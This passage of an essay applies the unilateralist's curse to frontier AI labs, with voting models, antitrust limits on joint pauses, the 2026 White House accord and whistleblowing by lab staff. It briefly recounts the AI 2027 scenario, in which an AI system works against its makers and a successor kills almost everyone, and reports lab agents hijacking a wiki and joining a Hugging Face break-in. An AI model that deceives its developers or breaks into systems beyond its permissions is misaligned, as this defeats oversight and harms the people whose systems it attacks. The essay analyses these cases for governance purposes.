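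Frontier labs are a milder case. People rarely found a lab unless they think the work is worth doing, but whether to approve a particular release later is a separate question, and founders learn things after they start. Suppose that only the most optimistic sixth of qualified people found labs, meaning those whose error about the whole enterprise is above +1, and that this error has a correlation of 0.5 with their error about a later release. Each founder then favours a harmful release (V = −1) 39.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a randomly chosen qualified person. A majority of five founders approves it 30.7% of the time, about ten times as often as a majority of five randomly chosen qualified people.

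Adding outsiders to the group prevents most harmful releases. If six randomly chosen qualified people join the five founders, a majority of the eleven approves the harmful release only 3.9% of the time. If the outsiders know less and their errors are typically twice as large, the figure is 14.3%, still less than half the founders' rate. The calculation assumes that the outsiders have no bias of their own, but people who volunteer to oversee AI labs may well be unusually worried.

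A founder can fear AI more than most people do and still overestimate V, because V is the value of going ahead compared with not going ahead. Amodei, for example, warns of catastrophe, but in the same essay he says he has worked on AI for twelve years because it could dramatically improve human life. He argues that not building it would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

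The selection continues after a lab opens, because employees who come to think the work harmful are more likely to leave. If they followed the advice to resign in protest, the remaining staff would on average view the work more favourably than before. In their 2016 article, Bostrom and colleagues mention an electorate of everyone whose ability to evaluate the initiative passes some threshold, which would include people who had left. For AI, this could also include academics, government testers and independent evaluators such as METR. Somebody would have to set the threshold, though, and many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for a lab or used to.

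### People who would live with the result

Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could carry out an initiative. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of other people it would affect think it would do more harm than good. A two-to-one vote seems a poor reason to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be morally better to hold or imagine a vote among everyone affected.

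A dangerous release could affect nearly everyone alive, and nobody can poll the world before each release. Legislatures and regulators would have to stand in for the public, which brings back the problem that each covers only one country.

Outsiders may also lack the information they need. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air, and they can't explain the method to millions of voters without making it public. This is less of an obstacle for a model's weights, because evaluators can test a model without publishing it, then tell the public that it can break into a hospital's network, but not how it does so. A secret training method is closer to the HIV case.

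### A member who will ignore the vote

A group may also have reason to exclude some actors who are able to act. Suppose four of five nations agree to vote on a geoengineering project and accept the result. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead with the project whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including it would be unfair, because the other nations are giving up some of their freedom to decide and it is not. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to accepting the result.

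Excluding a lab that acts on its own estimate when outvoted has no direct effect on whether a release happens. If V = −1 and one of five labs behaves this way, the chance that somebody releases is 17.0% whether or not that lab is excluded. The lab releases if it favours doing so, and otherwise a release needs three votes from the other four labs, with or without its vote.

A vote on a pause is different because a lab that secretly plans to carry on has good reason to vote for it. The lab would gain on any rivals that stopped. It therefore makes sense to let labs take part in such a vote only if they allow somebody to check whether they have stopped. But this rule may exclude the labs that most need restraining. A developer that publishes its weights as a matter of policy could stay outside the group, leaving the members in much the same position as a lab pausing alone.

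### When people want different things

The argument so far assumes that an initiative has one true value, which everyone is trying to estimate. But Bostrom and colleagues leave open exactly what the common good is, including how much the distribution of wellbeing matters. Two people can both want what is best for everyone, agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an initiative is good.

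Amodei writes that he feels the urgency of AI's benefits personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone else might accept all his forecasts about cures and catastrophes but be willing to wait much longer for the cures if that made a catastrophe less likely. The two could disagree about this without either being mistaken.

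Suppose the labs and the public agree about what a release would do, but the release is worth +1 by the labs' values and −1 by the public's. If each lab makes the usual errors in judging it, a majority of five approves the release 96.9% of the time. If the labs pool their evidence, they approve it 98.7% of the time. Better deliberation helps the labs judge the release more accurately by their own values, so the public is more likely to get an outcome it opposes. Adding labs with the same values has the same effect.

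The original reason for deferring to the majority was that a well-meaning lab makes the right choice more often if it does. That reason doesn't apply to a lab that loses a vote over values, since the others know no better than it does what it ought to care about. It might still defer out of fairness, because other people's claims count as much as its own, or because it agreed to the procedure beforehand.

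Fairness supports giving votes to the people affected, because being able to train a model doesn't entitle anyone to a bigger say in what happens to others. Fairness also changes the case for requiring more than a majority. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Correlated errors were a reason to require four votes out of five, but if the disagreement is about values, that requirement just gives opponents of a release more weight than its supporters. One could still defend it on moral rather than statistical grounds, as protection for people who could never undo the result.

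Seven labs can agree to bind one another, but they can't consent to a risk on behalf of people who have refused to run it.

Most disputes about AI probably involve disagreements about both values and facts. One way to separate them is to ask people for their forecasts, then ask what they would do if one set of forecasts were known to be correct. If they would all make the same choice, they disagree about the facts, and sharing evidence could help. Lex Fridman's podcast guests disagreed mostly about the facts, but they were prominent commentators, and the labs and the public may be further apart on values.

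### The mafia bosses

The 2013 working paper contains an objection that the 2016 article leaves out. If actors learn to defer to their group, groups that are already powerful will find it easier to act together. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses in a cartel that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, without considering what the others think. The bosses are not altruists, but a note adds that they might believe they are, in which case they would follow the principle of conformity and hold the cartel together.

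The objection was worth keeping because it applies well to AI companies. Labs that get used to waiting for one another can more easily hold back a dangerous model, but they can also more easily hold back a low-priced one, resist a law together or keep newcomers out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting outsiders' votes, which would help, but only if the labs can't ignore those votes.

Restraint and collusion can look the same from outside, since both involve competitors agreeing to supply less. A joint pause may also protect the leading lab's position and save every member money. The difference is whether people outside the group end up better off, which the members are poorly placed to judge. An agreement is easier to trust if it covers only models that have failed a published test, ends on a stated condition and is open to inspection. An agreement with secret terms, no end date and coverage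 of models that nobody thinks dangerous would look much more like a cartel. Sincere people could still sign an agreement that both reduces risk and raises their profits.

### What antitrust law allows

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American courts might treat a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, such an agreement.

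Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, since most people exposed to them are not parties to any transaction. A lab's lawyers would still have to consider triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

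*Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal, shows how the legal risk grows as developers make firmer commitments. The group would consist of frontier developers, and one developer's failed test could lead them all to pause related work. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, which raises little legal concern because the developers have made no agreement. In another version, each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement among the developers, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

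The commitments, notices and checks that make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement between labs. The legally safest pause is therefore one in which each lab still decides alone, but this kind of pause does the least to remove the unilateralist's curse.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model passes specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also partly answer the mafia objection, since legislators, not the labs, would set the terms. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

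Other specialists want smaller changes. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies, such as letters stating whether the government would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law gives labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

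### From open letters to 12 September

The best-known early attempt to get labs to pause was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. It asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused. Amodei says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

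In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Other developers didn't meet Anthropic's condition, so the offer didn't bind it. Anthropic said that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. It planned to talk with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other companies about better options for coordination.

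Individual employees of several labs signed the July letter on pacing, but they could not commit their employers. They said competitive pressure discouraged labs from slowing alone, and they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

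*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, proposes a different group for each of its three steps. The first step is to let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed itself to doing. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Authoritarian governments would join only in the third, through negotiations with democratic ones. Until then, Chinese labs would be outside the group but would still limit how much it could slow down. Amodei warns that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

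He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a broken promise but can't punish the lab for it.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote an hour after publication that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working out. Meta and the Chinese labs were not among the endorsers. The posts set no speed limit or date, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four companies agreed on what "slow" meant. That night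 David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed, largely on 12 September, to a slowdown that would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites the July letter as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety. This argument is very close to the mafia objection.

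The claim may be hard to prove, since American courts usually need more than similar behaviour by competitors to infer an agreement. But the suit shows that even public statements of support carry some legal risk. Sacks and the plaintiffs wanted different things, but both left the labs free to slow down separately. OpenAI did so later in September, and Anthropic did in November.

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).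 Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators had, however, worked on a narrow exemption earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The critics are right to distrust a broad exemption, which would let the labs choose the group's members and its terms. But if the labs aren't allowed to coordinate at all, the least worried lab largely sets the pace. A narrow exemption for pauses that an outside body triggers would avoid the worst of both problems.

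### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. This group was wider than that of 12 September because it included Meta and Nvidia, which supplies chips to the industry. The Chinese labs were again not part of it.

The companies promised four layers of controls, including internal checks, independent audits and board oversight. The accord has no legal force. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says it left room for later legislation. It also didn't slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies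 that agree to audits are not agreeing to produce less, so such an agreement should worry antitrust lawyers much less than a pause.

Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine reports that the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

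Each company keeps making its own decisions under the accord, so the number of actors stays the same. Good audits could still weaken the curse by making each company's estimates more accurate, but they would help much less with errors that the auditors share with the companies that hire them.

### The committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a much smaller group that faces a far more consequential decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that Agent-4, the AI system doing most of its research, is working against what its makers intend. Someone leaks the evidence to the press. The government then puts officials on an oversight committee with the company's executives. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only about two months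 behind.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the system, and its successor eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and replaces Agent-4 with safer systems.

The committee's members can examine the evidence in secret, which is an advantage over a public electorate. But the executives on it have spent years building the technology and would lose a great deal by stopping. Neither Congress nor the public has a vote, and most people learn of the danger only because of the leak.

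The second ending also shows why accuracy isn't enough when values differ. The committee makes the right decision about Agent-4 and humanity survives, but a handful of executives and officials now control the most powerful technology in history. They still have to decide what to use it for, and almost nobody else has agreed to let them make that decision.

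## The case for letting people act alone

In *AI 2027*, whoever leaked the evidence about Agent-4 acted alone, while colleagues who knew the same facts kept quiet. If the leaker had followed the principle of conformity, the public might never have known there was a decision to make.

Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 article that history contains many cases like this, and that "it is not at all clear" that following the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks and dissidents who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to suppress them.

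### Galileo and other dissidents

Galileo is the most awkward example. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation" in their 2013 working paper and left Galileo out of the 2016 article.

The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" doesn't help Galileo much. A lab can hold back a model's weights and still argue for their release, but Galileo made his arguments by publishing. If he had kept his observations to himself, other astronomers couldn't have checked them and would have had no new reason to change their minds. When the disputed action is sharing information, a person who defers to the group also keeps the group from learning that information.

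David Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from the concession about history and argues that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands when most of the profession saw no need; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis by employing them in his factories; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

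Hornbein also thinks many things already hold people back. People go along with a group's obvious mistakes, as Solomon Asch showed in experiments on conformity. They are loyal to their friends, and they fear punishments ranging from execution to a missed promotion. Above all, it is hard to find a better way of doing anything. A general principle of conformity would slow progress further, so Hornbein wants people who oppose a step to argue about its specific harms instead.

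Most of these examples don't meet the assumptions of the curse, which applies to people who share a goal but differ in their estimates of whether an action serves it. Tubman and Schindler did not share a goal with slaveholders and Nazis. Semmelweis could try handwashing on one ward and drop it if it failed. Petrov comes closest, but he refused to pass an alarm along, so his case supports letting one person block a catastrophic step but not letting one person take one.

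Hornbein accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says that its dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* count against this, since all of them disclosed weapons secrets for what they believed was the common good. The essay argues more strongly against a cruder rule, that one should never defy one's peers. This matters because that rule is easier to remember and to use against someone else.

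### Why the record might mislead

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember the successes more readily than the failures. The successes may have been rarer but more extreme, in which case they could still outweigh many small failures. If nine lone acts in ten each do 1 unit of harm and the tenth does 20 units of good, the average act does 1.1 units of net good. Hindsight also understates the case for acting alone, because nobody can list the discoveries that discouraged people never made.

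If one lone act in a thousand did 2,000 units of harm, the average would fall to about −0.9, yet a historian who looked at the first 300 acts would most likely find no such disaster. For most of history, few people could do that much damage alone, so the good record of past dissidents is little guide to what would happen with a technology that lets them do so.

The working paper also discusses luck. A gambler can win an irrational bet, but a bad strategy is unlikely to keep winning for centuries. If someone makes 100 independent even-money bets, each with a 40% chance of winning, the chance of coming out ahead is less than 2%. But if all 100 bets depend on the same fact, the chance is 40%. Bostrom and colleagues propose that generations of innovators were in effect all betting that science and innovation would be good for people, and that this single bet happened to pay off.

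This explanation could be true of science, but it doesn't explain Tubman or Schindler, whose success had nothing to do with whether technology is beneficial. It also makes the historical record nearly useless to both sides, because a single bet provides only one observation.

The best reply from defenders of acting alone is that other pressures used to hold people back too much. Scholars of past centuries deferred heavily to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. In that case, removing the curse while the deference remains could make things worse. The working paper compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

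In the five-actor model, correcting twice for the curse can be as bad as not correcting at all. The actors do best if each acts only when their estimate of an initiative's value exceeds about 1.13. Suppose fear of punishment has already raised everyone's bar to that level, and the actors then raise it by another 1.13 because they have read about the curse. They now miss a good initiative (V = +1) 58% of the time. If good and harmful initiatives are equally common, the average value is 0.21 per initiative, the same as for five naive actors who make no correction.

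Hornbein expects the old pressures to last as long as the human condition. But Bostrom and colleagues think they have weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours and prizes for being original and being first. Both could be right about different decisions, since a scientist gains by publishing a surprising result but may lose a job by publicly criticising an employer.

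### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg was an American military analyst with access to a secret government history of the Vietnam War, later called the Pentagon Papers. In 1971 he gave most of it to newspapers, revealing how hopeless the American military situation was. He faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg was wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have expected to lose, so under the principle he should have kept quiet.

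Their solution is to enlarge the group. Many members of the public, in America and abroad, might have voted for disclosure if asked. Suppose that 100 people had clearance and only 10 favoured a leak, while 60% of the public did. Adding just over 400 randomly chosen members of the public would change the expected majority from against the leak to in favour of it. Ellsberg could therefore have reached either verdict from the same opinions, depending on whom he counted.

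A principle this flexible can't guide someone who picks the group after working out how it would vote. It can still help someone whose reason for choosing the group would apply equally in other cases. A comment on Hornbein's essay points to one such reason. Many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed. Their silence may have reflected their own interests, so it was weak evidence about the common good, which is a reason to discount their votes whatever the documents contained.

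Counting the public doesn't excuse every leak, because the same standard gives a different answer for *The Progressive*. The magazine's staff also believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions that concerned it. But one could have asked the public, without revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, whether a magazine should print that information, and many people would surely have said no.

Ellsberg also couldn't poll the public about documents it had never heard of, so he would have had to imagine the vote, which would have biased the result towards his own opinion. The principle works better when someone with no stake in the answer, such as a court or an inspector, can check which group the actor consulted.

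### Disclosing dangers at AI companies

Employees of AI labs face a version of Ellsberg's problem. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wanted more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, and argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

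At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and was told only that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang was fired for opening an executive's email, but said the access dated from earlier work and the IT department had failed to remove it.

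OpenAI said that all three had more than once broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company called the matter a "breach of trust" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers called the stated reasons pretexts and warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues.

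Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because nobody has published what the researchers shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The curse is a serious worry for such secrets, because hundreds of employees may know them and they might help a thief steal a model's weights.

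News of an accident is different. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but the public didn't know until independent researchers revealed it. An employee who disclosed the hijacking earlier would have given the site's owners a chance to protect themselves without helping attackers much. There is no evidence that the three researchers disclosed anything about that incident, but it shows why the same rule shouldn't apply to all confidential information.

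The recipient of a disclosure also matters. An employee who puts a secret on the internet decides for everyone, while one who takes it to a regulator lets somebody else weigh the danger, which brings the decision closer to a group judgement. The law partly follows this distinction. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, says that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He doubts that it should protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and withholds judgement on the firings.

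Evaluators such as METR are often better equipped than a government office to understand a technical warning, but an employee needs the company's permission to talk to them. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access for six days. A company that decides which outsiders may hear a concern can keep that group as small as it likes.

Some employees have raised the alarm without revealing technical secrets. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and publicly warned that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with them. According to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News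 International, 2026), three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same legislation. Even if Coxon is wrong about the danger, legislators can check his warning and disagree with it.

Others have spoken anonymously. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Anonymity protects the sources but makes their evidence harder to judge, since readers can't tell what each one has seen or whether they all heard it from the same colleague.

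### When institutions catch the mistake

Armstrong's more general reason for tolerating people who act alone is that society often doesn't need each of them to be right. Courts, politics, markets and universities set people with partial or biased views against one another and can still reach decent results. Armstrong mentions Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who thought that traditions and institutions hold collective wisdom, but says one needn't share Burke's philosophy to notice that institutions adapt to past problems.

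Entrepreneurs are his best example. Most people think a typical new business idea is worthless, and they are usually right. The curse is therefore a fair warning to founders, who will probably fail, but it is a poor argument against entrepreneurship because failed businesses close at modest cost and everyone benefits from the few that succeed.

This protection fails when institutions can't see a mistake or can't reverse it. Armstrong writes that governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect and control pollution, so nobody stopped the company chemists who put lead in petrol. More recently, scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those checks suit ordinary research, but they were not designed for research that carries a small chance of causing a pandemic.

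In 2016 Armstrong called future AI new, under-regulated and subject to tail risk. Tail risk still applies, since many experts see some chance of a catastrophe. "New" no longer describes chatbots, but it does describe swarms of agents that break into other companies' computers.

Regulation has changed the most. In 2025, the European Union began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and California passed a law on frontier developers. In June 2026, the American government forced two models offline within hours. By October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

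Yet much of the oversight still depends on what companies choose to reveal. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) argued for mandatory independent audits, but Congress had not yet required them. The White House accord that followed was voluntary. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, objects that under such a system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so this is an advocate's view, but the record supports it. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

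Armstrong's judgement therefore still holds for open weights, which no regulator can recall, and for models that a lab uses only internally, which a regulator may not know about. It is weaker for a hosted product like Fable 5, where customers, rivals and officials can all spot a problem and the lab can fix it. The institutions that might catch a mistake with an internal model often need an employee to tell them about it, so people who speak up are part of the protection that makes other lone mistakes tolerable.

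### Using the curse to silence people

Hornbein observes that people sometimes invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. The argument is easy to misuse because it sounds modest. A manager could tell a worried employee that twenty colleagues have seen the same test results and none has complained, so the employee has probably overestimated the danger. A careful actor who supposes that everyone else has held back reasons in much the same way.

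An organisation that punishes dissent can't cite a lack of dissent as proof of safety, because employees may be staying silent out of fear. Suppose an employee thinks there is an even chance that a danger is real, and none of her twenty colleagues has spoken up. If each colleague would independently speak up with 20% probability if the danger were real, and none would if it weren't, their silence lowers the chance of a real danger from 50% to about 1%. But if fear of losing their jobs has cut that 20% to 2%, their silence lowers the chance only to about 40%.

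A majority can also contain far fewer opinions than people. One commenter on Hornbein's essay imagines that 90% of a population takes its view from a single guru, while the other 10% follow various gurus who all think the first is wrong. If there are ten dissenting gurus, every guru is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds are nearly 20,000 to 1 that the dissenters are right. A simple count of people would still make them look like reckless unilateralists. Real dissenters are rarely so independent, and may share a guru themselves, but the example shows why one should ask where the majority got its opinion.

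The commenter's advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. The advice works only if people can disagree openly without being punished. Anyone who cites the curse against a colleague should therefore be willing to name the harm they expect, explain why the others held back, and say who else could hear the colleague's case. If they can't, the colleague has little reason to defer.

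### Which way the pressure runs

Whether the principle of conformity helps depends on the pressures actors already face. Money, rivalry or fame can lead an actor to go ahead on weak evidence, while fear and loyalty can make the same actor demand strong evidence. The table shows the results for five actors with independent errors when such pressures determine how much evidence they require before acting. The last column assumes that initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

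| Estimate needed before acting | Harmful step taken (V = −1) | Good step missed (V = +1) | Average value per initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84.2% | under 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 42.2% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 89.1% | 0.05 |

If the existing bar is well below 1, the actors should hold back more. If it is 2 or 3, telling them about the curse would do harm, and they need protection or encouragement instead.

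A lab deciding whether to train or release a stronger model is probably near the top of the table. It could gain customers and investors by going ahead, and its rivals may go ahead if it doesn't. An employee deciding whether to report an accident to an outside evaluator is probably near the bottom. Both decisions can arise in the same company, so a general culture of boldness or caution would suit one of them badly.

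People are poor judges of the pressure on themselves, and a lab eager to publish its weights may see itself as Galileo resisting censorship. What happened to the last few people who took the same step is a better guide to that pressure. OpenAI's employees have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside safety groups. Coxon, who gave up a job, gained an audience of 100 million and an invitation to testify before New York's city council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such attention could tempt a later whistleblower to exaggerate, so the pressure may be starting to encourage public warnings rather than deter them.
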